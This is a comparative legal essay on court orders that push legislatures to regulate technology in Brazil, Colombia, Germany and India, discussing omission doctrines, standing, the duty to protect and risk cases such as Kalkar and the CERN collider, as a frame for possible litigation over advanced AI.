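# Court orders that compel legislatures to regulate technology: Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India and the case of advanced AI

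## What a legislative omission is and what courts can do about it

Courts that review legislation usually deal with laws that exist. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court finds that a statute violates the constitution, it normally declares the statute void, and nobody has to carry out the ruling. *Nichtumsetzung eines Regelungsauftrags des Bundesverfassungsgerichts durch den Gesetzgeber* (2018), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, explains that such a statute counts as ineffective from the start and that other courts stop applying it. In June 2024, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) dealt with a missing law. The constitution of 1988 promises workers extra pay for strenuous work "as established by law", but Congress had never passed that law. In *Ação direta de inconstitucionalidade por omissão 74* (2024), the STF held that this omission violated the constitution, even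 though several bills on the subject were pending. The court had no statute to strike down, and somebody still had to decide which work is strenuous and how much more it should pay.

A legislative omission is a legislature's failure to pass a law that the constitution requires. Colombia's Constitutional Court said in *Sentencia C-543/96* (1996) that the constitution must state this duty expressly, and that a legislature does not commit an omission in this sense by merely neglecting its general job of making laws. Showing that such a duty exists is a separate step, with its own tests.

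A constitution can still contain many express duties to legislate. Barros reports in *Da norma à realidade, da abstração à materialidade* that the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies counts 481 constitutional provisions that call for a further law. Of these, 196 still lack one, and for 94 of those nobody has introduced a bill in the Chamber. Brazil's 2025 court order on automation is based on one of the 481, which gives workers "protection on account of automation, as established by law". Petitioners in India and Colombia have also gone to court over AI. Whether judges could use the same powers to compel laws on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them) depends first on what those powers are.

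### Absolute and relative omissions

An omission is absolute when no law on the matter exists. One example is the missing Brazilian rule on strenuous work. Another is the labour statute that article 53 of Colombia's 1991 constitution requires Congress to pass. Sur's *El fraude del poder legislativo y la inconstitucionalidad por omisión absoluta* criticises Congress for not having passed it after 34 years.

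An omission is relative when a law exists but leaves out people, cases or safeguards that the constitution requires it to cover. Bavaria once paid a child-raising benefit but excluded parents of certain nationalities, which the German court held to be unequal treatment. As an example of a missing safeguard, the Colombian judgment of 1996 gives a law that sets up a legal procedure but omits the right of defence.

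With a relative omission, the court can suspend the existing text or extend it to the excluded group, which lawyers call an additive ruling. There may still be more than one way to fix the law. Bavaria could have dropped the nationality condition, chosen another criterion or abolished the benefit. The German judges left that choice to the Bavarian parliament, but ruled that the law would become void if parliament missed the deadline. With an absolute omission, the court has no text to suspend or extend, so any rule it supplies will be its own.

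In Colombia the distinction also decides whether the Constitutional Court will hear the case. In 1996 a claimant, Hugo Alberto Marín, objected that Congress had never passed the laws needed to implement two constitutional remedies. He asked the court to set Congress a reasonable deadline and, if Congress missed it, to have the government seek special powers to make the rules itself. The court refused. It reasoned that the public action of unconstitutionality, the procedure by which any citizen may challenge a statute, requires judges to compare a legislative act with the constitution, and where the legislature has not acted there is nothing to compare. This reasoning concerns only the form of the action, and the judges did not say that Congress had fulfilled its duty.

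Under a rule of this kind, the outcome depends heavily on how the court classifies the omission, which can be hard to predict. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-408/23* (2023), a claimant challenged the pension law, which lets women retire at 57 and men at 62 but gives no age for people of non-binary gender. The claimant called this a relative omission, which seems reasonable under the 1996 definition because it includes laws that exclude a group from a benefit others receive. The Court nonetheless classified the omission as absolute and declined to rule. It urged Congress to consider whether non-binary people need separate treatment in the pension system.

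### The orders, from weakest to strongest

Courts that do find an omission, or at least a gap that troubles them, have roughly six kinds of order to choose from.

1. A declaration states that the legislature has violated the constitution by failing to act, and leaves the next step to the legislature.
2. An appeal to the legislature, which Colombians call an *exhorto*, asks it to pass a law and attaches no sanction.
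3. A deadline order gives the legislature a fixed time in which to pass the law.
4. A court-made interim rule is a rule that the judges write themselves and that applies until the legislature passes its own.
5. A halt to the activity forbids the unregulated conduct, or forbids officials to license it, until a law exists.
6. A structural order is a set of commands to several public bodies to repair a widespread failure while the court supervises their progress, as Indian judges do through continuing mandamus, the practice of keeping a case open and issuing one order after another to the government.

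These orders are ranked roughly by how much control the court takes. Judges combine them freely, and a deadline often comes with an interim rule that takes effect if the legislature misses it. The first two could also be swapped, because the appeal in German practice is weaker than a declaration of breach. *Ação direta de inconstitucionalidade por omissão* (Cambuhy Júnior, 2025) describes the German appeal as a warning, given in the reasons of a judgment that upholds the existing law, that the law will become unconstitutional if parliament does not change it.

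The legal strength of a ruling also does not determine how the legislature responds. Cambuhy Júnior relays a claim by the Brazilian jurists Paulo Gustavo Gonet Branco and Gilmar Mendes that no German legislature is on record as having refused to legislate once the Constitutional Court had confirmed its duty to do so. But looking only for refusals may miss cases where the legislature failed to act. According to the Bundestag's research service, the Court twice called in vain for higher allowances for civil servants with three or more children, and the legislature raised them only after a third decision set a final deadline and a fallback payment.

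At the far end of the scale, judges can give very detailed orders. In 2020, a Colombian court ordered the health ministry to adapt its online prescribing tool so that doctors could use it for treatments outside public funding, according to a later decision published by the Rama Judicial, the country's judiciary.

### Who may sue, and under what law

Of the four countries, only Brazil has legal actions created specifically for legislative omissions, and it has two. The German, Colombian and Indian courts developed their responses to missing laws from general powers to protect rights or review statutes.

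| Route | Legal basis | Who may sue | Against whom | What the court may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: direct action for omission (ADO) | Constitution, art. 103 §2; Law 9.868/1999, arts. 12-A to 12-H, added in 2009 | The President; the governing boards of the Senate, the Chamber and the state assemblies; state governors; the Prosecutor-General; the federal bar council; parties with seats in Congress; national union confederations and professional associations | The branch or administrative body responsible for the omission | Declaration and notice; for administrative bodies, 30 days or another reasonable period; interim measures |
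| Brazil: writ of injunction | Constitution, art. 5 LXXI; Law 13.300/2016 | Any person or organisation that claims the right in question; for groups, public prosecutors, public defenders, parties, unions and associations | The authority with power to issue the missing rule | A deadline, then conditions for using the right if the deadline passes |
| Germany: constitutional complaint | Basic Law, art. 94(1) (art. 93(1) until December 2024); Federal Constitutional Court Act, §§ 35 and 90 | Anyone who plausibly alleges a violation of their own basic rights | Public authority, including the legislature | Declaration that a law is void or incompatible with the constitution; deadline; transitional rules |
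| Colombia: tutela | Constitution, art. 86 | Anyone facing a violation of, or threat to, their fundamental rights | Any public authority; private parties in listed cases | An order to act or to stop acting |
| Colombia: public action of unconstitutionality | Constitution, arts. 40 and 241; Decree 2067/1991 | Any citizen | An existing statute, so relative omissions only | Striking down; additive ruling; appeal to the legislature |
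| India: writ petitions, including public interest litigation | Constitution, arts. 32, 142 and 226 | A person whose rights are at stake; in public interest litigation, any member of the public acting in good faith | Under art. 32, the state; under art. 226, any person or authority | Directions, orders and writs; in the Supreme Court, any order needed for "complete justice" |

Brazil's drafters borrowed the ADO from Portugal's constitution of 1976, which followed a Yugoslav model of 1974. They hesitated over how strong to make it. One member of the constituent assembly, quoted by Barros, called the idea of the court giving Congress a deadline "a little shocking". By Cambuhy Júnior's account, an early draft would have let the STF issue a resolution with the force of law if Congress missed its deadline. The next draft removed that power but kept the deadline, and the final text removed the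 deadline too. The Senado Federal's *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil* requires the STF to notify the competent branch "for the adoption of the necessary actions". It sets a time limit, of thirty days, only where an administrative body is at fault.

For years the STF read that wording literally and held that an ADO could produce only formal notice. Congress loosened the rule in 2009 by adding a chapter to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 9.868, de 10 de novembro de 1999* (1999). In cases of exceptional urgency and importance, the chapter lets an absolute majority of the justices suspend an incomplete law, halt court cases or administrative proceedings, or take any "other measure" the court sees fit. In a recent case over the missing law on the creation of municipalities, the Senate still argued that separation of powers made the claimant's requests legally impossible. Justice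 Dias Toffoli answered in his vote (Toffoli, 2024) that the 2009 statute had overridden the older case law and expressly allowed interim measures. The phrase "other measure" is probably the most important one in the chapter for anyone who wants the STF to do more than give formal notice.

An ordinary resident cannot file an ADO, but any party with a seat in Congress can, so the restriction is less of a barrier in practice than the list of claimants suggests. Individuals can seek a writ of injunction, but only if they cannot use a constitutional right because the implementing rule is missing. A general worry about a technology would not be enough. The statute governing the writ provides for stronger orders than are available in an ADO. The Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.300, de 23 de junho de 2016* (2016) directs the court to set a reasonable deadline and to fix the terms on which the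 claimant may use the right if the deadline passes. The judge can skip the deadline if the same authority has already ignored one in an earlier writ. The ruling normally binds only the parties, though the court may extend it to everyone where the right requires it, and it lapses once the legislature passes its own law.

*Die echte Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Pestalozza, 2007) describes Germany's constitutional complaint as open to anyone who can allege, with at least some plausibility, that public authority has violated their basic rights. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that a legislature can violate these rights by failing to act. The Court's power over remedies comes from § 35 of its governing statute, which lets it decide who carries out a judgment and how. The judges read this provision broadly. Where voiding a law would leave a harmful gap or take a choice away from parliament,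 the Court can declare the law incompatible with the constitution without voiding it, keep it in force for a time and tell parliament to replace it.

The Court can admit a complaint about a legislative omission and still reject it. Two taxpayers once complained that parliament had not reformed the unequal taxation of pensions after the Court had told it to. The judges admitted the complaints but rejected them, because the reform was difficult and parliament had not yet taken too long. In a case closer to technology, the Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021) recognised that the state must help protect computer systems against attacks by third parties. This is an instance of the duty to protect, the German doctrine that the state must guard basic rights against harm by private actors, if necessary by passing laws. But the Court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible, because the complainants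 had not shown in enough detail how the existing rules fell short and had not first tried the other remedies open to them.

Colombian law has no action designed for challenging an absolute omission. Espinosa Hios and Hernández Vanegas argue that this gap leaves several constitutional guarantees with little effect. The tutela, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, covers omissions by any public authority, and people have filed it against legislators. In a 2023 case published by the Rama Judicial, a man sued 28 members of Congress, but he sought only a reply to a petition he had sent them, a much narrower remedy than an order to pass a statute.

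India's constitution has no provision on legislative omissions. Article 32 lets people go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce their fundamental rights, and article 226 gives the High Courts a similar power that extends to other legal purposes. Article 142 lets the Supreme Court make whatever order "complete justice" requires in a case before it. From around 1980, judges also relaxed the rules on who may sue, allowing public interest litigation, in which someone petitions on behalf of people too poor or too scattered to do it themselves. Indian courts have generally declined to order Parliament to legislate and have directed the government instead, sometimes through rules the courts wrote themselves. Cambuhy Júnior counts India among the forerunners of the Brazilian action because its Supreme Court came to fill legislative gaps with provisional rules, although no text expressly provided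 for this.

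## Showing that the constitution requires a law

A claimant with standing must still prove that the constitution obliges the legislature to pass a particular law and that the legislature has broken that obligation. The duty is easiest to prove in Brazil, where the constitution often mentions the missing law. German judges infer duties to legislate from basic rights. Colombian judges look only at gaps in existing statutes. Indian judges refuse to order the legislature to pass a statute, although they have recognised many unwritten rights.

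### Express commands in Brazil

Brazilian lawyers call a clause such as the one on strenuous work a norm of limited effectiveness, because people cannot fully use the right until the legislature acts. The clause still has legal force before then. David, Cunha Júnior and David write in *Ações Diretas de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão e Direitos Fundamentais Trabalhistas* that it gives workers a legal advantage from the start, namely the legislature's duty to fill in the details.

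A claimant who relies on a clause like this needs very little legal theory. In the strenuous-work case, Justice Gilmar Mendes, who wrote the leading vote for the STF, quoted the words "as established by law" and checked whether such a law existed. The labour code defines unhealthy and dangerous work, which the same clause covers, but not strenuous work. The only exception was a provision for federal civil servants, which itself needed further rules. The Prosecutor-General had also argued that the gap violated the ban on insufficient protection, a test developed in Germany under which protection must not fall below the minimum the constitution requires. Mendes recorded that argument but decided the case without relying on it.

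The difficulty of the subject did not excuse Congress from legislating. During the drafting of the 1988 constitution, deputy Ubiratan Spinelli proposed deleting the word "strenuous" because it would be so difficult to define, but the drafting committee's rapporteur rejected the amendment. Mendes agreed that the concept was difficult but said that defining it was the legislature's job.

A temporary rule does not satisfy the duty to legislate either. The transitional provisions of Brazil's constitution give fathers five days of leave until Congress passes a law on paternity leave. Justice Marco Aurélio would have dismissed the case because a rule already existed. According to David and colleagues, most of the other justices instead followed Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who reasoned that a temporary rule could not permanently take the place of the missing law.

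This route is limited to the subjects the drafters thought to mention. The Prosecutor-General has used it in a series of actions over arbitrary dismissal, the deliberate withholding of wages and workers' participation in management, each of which has its own clause in the constitution. A claimant has to argue from something more general when no clause mentions the danger.

### Germany's duty to protect

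German judges have based that more general argument on the right to life. In its *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must actively protect developing life as well as refrain from attacking it. The court therefore struck down a law that exempted abortions in the first twelve weeks from punishment. Two judges dissented, objecting that basic rights exist to protect people from the state and that the majority had turned them into a reason for the state to punish.

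The Federal Constitutional Court has since applied the duty well beyond abortion. In its 2021 order on Germany's Climate Change Act, it held that the state must protect life and health against the risks of global warming. The duty applies before any harm has occurred and extends to future generations, although people not yet born have no rights that can be enforced now. The court held that the duty applies even though Germany cannot stop climate change alone, and that for this reason the government must also work for a solution through negotiations and treaties.

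In its second abortion judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) gave its main answer on how much protection the state must provide by establishing the ban on insufficient protection. The state must take enough legal and practical measures to achieve appropriate and effective protection, taking competing interests into account. Parliament chooses the means, and judges check whether it assessed the situation in a "justifiable manner". How much room they give it depends on the subject, how well a law's effects can be predicted, and the importance of the interests at stake.

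The climate order states the test for a breach in its current form. The Federal Constitutional Court will find one if:

1. the state has taken no precautionary measures at all;
2. its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required goal; or
3. its measures fall significantly short of that goal.

Few modern states will fail on the first ground, since some law usually touches on any serious danger. The second is also hard to prove. In the climate case, the Federal Constitutional Court's example of a failure on this ground was a strategy that cut greenhouse gas emissions without aiming for climate neutrality. Most disputes will therefore be about the third ground. The 1993 judgment helps claimants there, because the Court warned against reading an earlier decision to mean that any measure not "completely inadequate" would satisfy the duty to protect human life.

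The test also led to different results in the two cases. In 1993 the judges accepted parliament's plan to rely on counselling in early pregnancy instead of criminal punishment, even though experts disagreed about whether it would work. But they struck down the provision declaring abortions after counselling lawful, and found the rules on counselling too weak. In 2021 the court found no breach of the duty to protect. The complainants won instead because the statute allowed so much carbon dioxide to be emitted before 2030 that people would face severe restrictions on their freedom afterwards. That argument depended on an existing statute with irreversible effects, so it would be harder to make where parliament had passed no law.

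Parliament can also raise the standard that judges hold it to. The Basic Law imposes a general duty to protect the natural foundations of life but sets no figures. Parliament's climate statute had set a target of limiting warming to well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and the Court treated that target as the constitutional standard.

### The essential-matters rule

When the state itself uses a technology, another German doctrine is often more useful to a claimant. Under the essential-matters rule, parliament, rather than ministers or officials, must decide questions essential to basic rights. The Constitutional Court derives the rule from democracy and the rule of law. It applied the rule to nuclear power in 1978, in the Kalkar case about a fast-breeder reactor. In 2003 it held that Baden-Württemberg could not refuse to employ a teacher because she wore a headscarf, since the state's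 parliament had passed no sufficiently clear law on this. The Court left the choice to that parliament, which passed a ban the following year.

The rule determines who must decide and sets no minimum level of protection. Breaching it also has a different result from breaching the duty to protect. If parliament passes no law, the officials have to stop what they are doing, and parliament needs to legislate only if it wants them to continue. The rule does not cover what a private company does unless officials have to authorise it.

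### Colombia's list of criteria

In Colombia, a claimant must identify a defective statute before arguing that the legislature has a duty to act, because the Constitutional Court refuses to review absolute omissions. *Sentencia C-041/02* (2002) defines an absolute omission broadly, as a total lack of rules on any aspect of life that the law could regulate. A new technology that no statute mentions fits that definition.

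Two of the nine judges who decided the leading case in 1996, Eduardo Cifuentes Muñoz and Alejandro Martínez Caballero, thought the refusal rested on a mistake. They agreed that the Court should not rule in that case, but rejected the idea that legislative silence leaves judges with nothing to review. Their separate opinion, published with the judgment of the Corte Constitucional, gave the example of a clause requiring Congress to make it a crime to evade certain revenues from state monopolies. If Congress passes no such law, the rule in practice is that people may evade these revenues without punishment, and judges can compare that rule with the constitution. This reasoning seems logically right, and it applies to any private activity that is lawful only because nobody has regulated it. But the majority relied on the text listing the Court's powers, which refers to reviewing laws, and the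 separate opinion did not change the case law.

For relative omissions, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-185 de 2002* (2002) gives five conditions, all of which a claimant must meet:

1. There is a specific provision from which the omission arises.
2. The provision excludes cases that it should have covered because they are comparable, or lacks an element that the constitution makes essential.
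3. There is no sufficient reason for leaving them out.
4. As a result, the excluded cases are worse off than those the provision covers.
5. The omission breaches a specific duty that the constitution places on the legislature.

The fourth condition fits cases where a group is denied a benefit better than cases where a safeguard is missing, because a missing safeguard may harm everyone equally. The fifth again requires a specific duty, so it is not enough for a claimant to show that a statute could be better.

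A claim can easily fail before the judges reach its substance, as happened in the 2002 case. Martín Leonardo Suárez Varón challenged a new code of criminal procedure that made release before trial depend on a deposit or an insurance policy worth at least one month's minimum wage. The old code had let people without money give a sworn undertaking instead. The new one dropped this option, which looks like a strong case of unequal treatment, but the Court declined to rule because he had challenged the wrong articles. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-1009/05* (2005), another claim failed because the claimant had not argued it fully enough, and in 2006 the Court turned away a third because it was really about an absolute omission.

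### India's refusal to command a legislature

Indian claimants rarely have trouble finding a constitutional right to rely on, but they have difficulty obtaining a remedy. Article 21 of the constitution says only that the state may not take a person's life or liberty except by a procedure established by law, but the Supreme Court has read into it a right to live with dignity, protection against torture and, in 2017, a right to privacy.

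In 1971, the Supreme Court of India held in *Narinder Chand Hem Raj*, a case brought by a liquor trader who wanted a tax exemption, that no court can order a legislature to enact a particular law. It repeated this in 1989 in a dispute over the pay of its own staff. The Court gave its fullest explanation in *Dr. Ashwani Kumar versus Union of India and Another* (2019). Kumar, a former law minister, asked it to order the government to enact a law against torture in custody. He had unusually strong support for his request. He had chaired the parliamentary committee that recommended such a law in 2010, the Law Commission had recommended one in 2017, and he cited official figures of 1,674 deaths in custody over eleven months.

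The Court dismissed the application. Justice Sanjiv Khanna reasoned that the separation of powers belongs to the basic structure of the constitution, the core that even an amendment cannot remove. He said that legislators, unlike judges, represent a wide range of interests, debate the alternatives and answer to voters. Legislators choose between values when they pass a law, while judges work out how existing rules apply to the dispute before them and make law only in small steps as they do so. He cited an earlier decision in which seven judges had refused to set a general time limit for criminal trials because that would amount to legislating.

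Kumar also argued that two provisions of the constitution, one on respect for international law and one on carrying out treaties, required India to pass a law based on the UN convention against torture. India had signed the convention in 1997 but never ratified it. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court rejects plea seeking legislation on custodial torture* reports that the Court accepted the Attorney General's answer on the treaty provision, article 253. That article gives Parliament the power to legislate but does not require it to do so.

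An obvious objection to the Indian position is that the same Court has written detailed rules of its own, for example on how police must treat people they arrest. An order to legislate would at least leave the content to elected members. Khanna's order also quotes an earlier opinion that supports the other side, in which Justice S.B. Sinha wanted courts to "enlarge the field of checks and balances to include governmental inaction". The Court answers that guidelines enforce an existing right, while a statute is a new political choice. That answer works for rules about arrests but is less convincing for a subject on which somebody first has to decide what the rules should be. There, the Court's reasoning counts against judge-made rules as much as against orders to Parliament.

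### How long is too long, and whether pending bills help

A legislature does not have to carry out even an express duty at once. In Brazil, an omission becomes unconstitutional only when the law has been missing for longer than a reasonable period of deliberation. The STF has not said how long that is. When it ruled, the law on strenuous work had been missing for more than 35 years and the law on creating municipalities for more than ten. In a third case, over a fund to guarantee the payment of labour-court awards, a bill had been pending for sixteen years. These are easy cases, so they give little guidance on a duty that is three or four years old.

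Neither the bill in that third case nor the several bills on strenuous work excused Congress. Mendes accepted that some laws take time, and noted that the constitution exempts legal codes from its fast-track procedure. He also accepted that hard negotiation is part of democracy. But a legislature can breach its duty by failing to decide on a bill as well as by failing to introduce one, since otherwise a single member could protect Congress indefinitely by filing a draft.

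India's courts have been far more generous to the government. Kumar first petitioned in 2016, and in November 2017 the judges closed the case after the Attorney General told them that the government was seriously considering the Law Commission's report. Two years later there was still no statute, and the government explained that it had needed to consult the states and had sent them three reminders. The Week (2019) reported that the bench dismissed the new plea, observing that a law was under "active consideration". The Court's reasons about the separation of powers would have been enough for dismissal even if nobody had been drafting a bill.

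In Germany, the time parliament has to legislate depends mainly on the problem. Parliament got extra time to reform the taxation of pensions because the subject was difficult. On climate change, by contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court said that the duty to act becomes more urgent as the remaining carbon budget shrinks. Parliament can also breach its duty after passing an adequate law, because the 1993 judgment requires it to monitor the effects of a new approach and improve the law if it fails. For a technology that changes quickly, this duty to monitor and improve the law may matter more than the duty to pass a first statute.

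None of Colombia's five conditions concerns time. A statute that leaves out something essential is defective from the day it takes effect. The 1996 judgment, however, lists the lack of any constitutional time limit among scholars' arguments against reviewing absolute omissions.

### One case under four constitutions

Suppose a city's police install cameras at railway stations and compare every passenger's face with a list of wanted people. No statute mentions facial recognition, and a commuter wants the legislature to pass one that does.

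In Germany the commuter could probably stop the cameras. The police are collecting personal data themselves, so the commuter does not need to rely on the duty to protect. Interference with basic rights requires a statute, and under the essential-matters rule a general clause on police powers would be a weak basis for scanning thousands of people who are not under suspicion. The case would normally have to go through the ordinary courts first. But the commuter would not get an order to legislate, because parliament could comply by leaving the cameras off.

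Brazil offers the best chance of a ruling against the legislature itself. A 2022 constitutional amendment guarantees the protection of personal data, on terms to be set by law. The general data protection law of 2018 excludes public security and leaves it to separate legislation. If Congress has not passed that legislation, the duty is fairly clear and the gap is easy to identify. The commuter would need a party or another body on the constitutional list to bring the direct action for omission. Pending bills alone would not be a defence. The weak point is timing, because Congress could say that the amendment is less than five years old, and the STF's cases involved delays of at least twice that.

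A Colombian claim that "there is no law on facial recognition" would fail at once because it alleges an absolute omission. The commuter would have a better chance arguing that an existing statute on police powers or personal data lacks a safeguard required by the constitutional guarantee for the handling of personal data. The government would reply that the statute was never about facial recognition, so the claim still alleges an absolute omission. Either side could win. A tutela might get the commuter's own data deleted or the scanning stopped, but it would not normally produce a statute.

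India's Supreme Court would accept that the scanning affects privacy under article 21, and it has said that restrictions on privacy need a basis in law. It could therefore declare the practice unlawful or issue guidelines for the police. A request that it order Parliament to legislate would fail under the reasoning in *Ashwani Kumar*, which was also an obstacle for a 2026 petition about AI.

If a chain of shops runs the cameras instead of the police, the German claim becomes much harder, because the essential-matters rule no longer helps and the commuter has to rely on the duty to protect. Since German data protection law already provides some protection, the commuter would have to show how dangerous the cameras are and that the existing rules fall significantly short. In Brazil the 2018 law does cover private companies, so Congress can say that it has already legislated. The Colombian claim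 may improve, because a data protection statute now plainly applies and the commuter can attack it as incomplete. In India the commuter still could not get an order to Parliament.

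## Proving a danger when the science is uncertain

A claimant who relies on a general duty to protect has to prove a danger. This requirement hardly matters in Brazil's omission cases, because the constitution lists the subjects that need a law, so nobody has to show, for example, that strenuous work does harm. It matters a great deal in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court has decided six major cases on technological risk since 1978 and issued an order to parliament only in the climate case.

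| Case | Technology | Claim | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar (1978) | Fast-breeder reactor | Parliament must set specific criteria for this type of reactor | Best possible protection, but citizens must bear risks beyond "practical reason" | The Court upheld the statute |
| Mülheim-Kärlich (1979) | Conventional nuclear reactor | Officials approved changes without hearing the public again | Ignoring licensing rules that protect life can violate the right to life | The Court rejected the complaint |
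| Aircraft noise (1981) | Jet aircraft | Parliament let the noise rules fall behind | Breach only if the law has evidently become untenable | The Court rejected the complaint |
| Collider (2010) | CERN's particle accelerator | Germany must get CERN to limit the energy of its experiments | A coherent account of how the harm would happen | The Court declined to hear the complaint |
| Software flaws (2021) | Police spyware | Parliament must regulate what police do with flaws unknown to developers | A duty exists, but complainants must discuss all the existing rules | Inadmissible |
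| Climate (2021) | Greenhouse gas emissions | Parliament must cut emissions faster | Parliament must heed reliable signs of irreversible harm and spread the burden over time | Partial success, with a deadline |

### How likely the harm must be

In German safety law, whether something is a danger depends on how probable the damage is and how large it could be (Marburger 1981). In exceptional cases, even a remote possibility of damage is enough to establish a danger.

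The Kalkar case applied this idea to nuclear power. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The licensing clause in the Atomic Energy Act required "every necessary precaution" in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for breeders, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

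In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause, reading it to require that accidents be as unlikely as possible, with a stricter limit where the consequences would be worse. But parliament did not have to demand certainty, so officials could license a reactor even though nobody could absolutely rule out an accident. The Court called the remaining possibility of an accident residual risk. It said that doubts beyond the threshold of "practical reason" come from the limits of human knowledge, and that everyone in a technological society has to bear them.

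The Court has never said how low the probability of harm must be to be acceptable. If probability and damage were simply multiplied, an accident that could kill ten million people would call for action at a millionth of the probability required for one that could kill ten. For the worst cases, the judges seem to apply a stricter standard than this. In the collider case, the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) said that apocalyptic harm is acceptable as a possible result of a research project only if it is practically impossible by the current state of science and technology. If there is a comprehensible way for a catastrophe to happen, and scientists are discussing it or at least cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and, if it takes part in the activity itself, stop doing so.

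Read on their own, those sentences would give a claimant a very strong case, but judges mostly let somebody else decide whether the conditions hold.

### Who weighs the evidence

In Kalkar, the Court found the executive better equipped than parliament to assess the risks of a reactor and keep adjusting the safety measures. The judges thought that rigid standards in the statute could make people less safe by holding back better safeguards. The Court compared three phrases that a statute can use to tie officials to technical knowledge. "Generally recognized technical rules" lets officials follow the majority of practising engineers, but those rules lag behind the technology. "State of the art" drops the need for general recognition, which makes the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to "existing scientific knowledge".

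A single open-ended sentence in a statute may satisfy the constitution if it binds officials to current science, which makes it harder to argue that a court should order a detailed technology law. A statute is still required, however, and a court in Hesse halted a genetic engineering plant in 1989 because there wasn't one.

The court also declined to take evidence on whether an industry of fast breeders would threaten people's freedom, as the lower court feared. The plant at Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. The judges said no legal criteria existed for second-guessing such a forecast. The project was abandoned in 1991, and the reactor never ran.

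Judges who cannot resolve a scientific dispute can still check whether officials followed the required procedure. The Court took this approach a year later, in a case about a conventional reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. A local woman complained that the authority had let the builders change the plans without a new public hearing. The Court held that by licensing such a dangerous plant, the state shares responsibility for the danger. Because the licensing procedure exists to protect people's rights to life and health, officials who disregard its rules can violate those rights. She lost, but the principle was useful to later claimants because it does not require them to prove that an accident is likely. In 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the plant's first permit over failings in the handling of earthquake risk, and the reactor shut down after little more than a year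 of commercial operation.

### The duty to revise outdated laws

The duty to monitor and improve a law, which the Court applied to abortion in 1993, already appears in Kalkar. The Court said there that parliament may have to examine whether to keep a law when unforeseen developments call its basis into question, and that all branches of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. If the dangers that the lower court feared came to look probable, parliament would again have a duty to act. But the Court left that judgement to the "responsible political organs", so parliament would largely decide for itself whether it had to act.

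Residents near Düsseldorf airport tested this duty in a complaint that the Court decided in 1981. They argued that jets and growing traffic had made the rules on aircraft noise outdated. The Court agreed that parliament can have a duty to improve a law, but said it would find a breach only if a rule that was once lawful had evidently become constitutionally untenable and parliament had done nothing about it or made obviously misguided corrections. The residents lost because parliament had passed an aircraft noise act in 1971 and researchers could not yet say reliably how much noise people can tolerate.

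The judges set no timetable for reviewing the law, but parliament eventually did. According to a review of the act by the federal environment ministry (BMUV), a 2007 revision required the government to report to parliament on the noise limits by 2017 and at least every ten years after that, taking account of new research and aviation technology. A ten-year interval may be reasonable for aircraft, which airlines keep in service for decades, but it would be far too slow for most software.

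The climate order made the duty considerably stronger. The Court said that the Basic Law's environmental clause, article 20a, permanently obliges parliament to adapt environmental law to the latest science, and that judges can review whether it has done so. New and sufficiently reliable findings might require parliament to adopt a stricter temperature target. Parliament would have to justify moving to a weaker one, unless research showed that warming does less damage than now feared. All this rests on article 20a, so someone worried about a technology with no environmental effects would have to rely on the older, weaker version of the duty.

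### The collider complaint

The complainant in the collider case was a German citizen living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN was about to collide protons in its new Large Hadron Collider at energies no laboratory had reached before. Under one theory of gravity, the collisions might produce miniature black holes. She feared one of them could grow and destroy the Earth, at worst within five years. She wanted Germany, as a member state, to press CERN to keep to the energies of older accelerators until someone had empirically disproved the danger.

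Most physicists ruled this out for several independent reasons. They expected any such black hole to evaporate immediately, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. Cosmic rays have also always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without visible harm, an argument that holds even if Hawking was wrong. Very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, could not exist if miniature black holes could destroy them. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) had reviewed the black-hole scenario and several others for CERN and found no risk. Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, had examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service.

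The complaint failed because, as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported, she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The Court set out what such an account needs:

- The complainant must first show that a danger exists. Isolated warnings are not enough, and neither is a general distrust of the laws of physics.
- She must deal with the arguments against her theory.
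- In an advanced science, she must argue at an adequate technical level, and her supporting assumptions must not contradict well-established knowledge.
- The chain of causes must be open to independent testing, and she must not have made it up to fit the one experiment she opposes.

Her supporting ideas included an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity. By her own account, nobody had published this part of the theory or even worked it out in outline.

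These requirements applied no matter how large the feared disaster was. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could stop any research project by warning of a catastrophe invented for the purpose. The judges distinguished the two nuclear cases because everyone agreed that a reactor contains lethal radioactivity and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it, whereas at CERN the parties disagreed about whether there was any danger at all.

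Under the collider order, German courts can still consider a claim about an unlikely catastrophe if the claimant gives a coherent account of how it could happen. The order excludes claims whose only support is that nobody has disproved them. Suppose a state laboratory plans to make a flu virus more contagious, and a neighbour fears that it will escape and start a pandemic. The chance in any one year may be tiny, but biologists know how flu spreads, dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories before, and specialists can argue about the odds using evidence. The neighbour's account is coherent, so the Court's rule that greater harm needs less probability would apply.

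A coherent account would get the neighbour's complaint considered, but it would not win the case. Judges check whether the government has considered all the tenable scientific findings and assessed them properly, but they do not settle scientific controversies themselves. If the government has done this, it may rely on knowledge that counts as scientifically well tested. A minority theory does not justify intervention merely because the majority cannot refute it. The neighbour's best argument would therefore probably be that the government had failed to investigate the risk or had ignored a serious body of research. The Court did say that public bodies have a heightened responsibility when they enter unknown territory and must gather information as broadly as possible.

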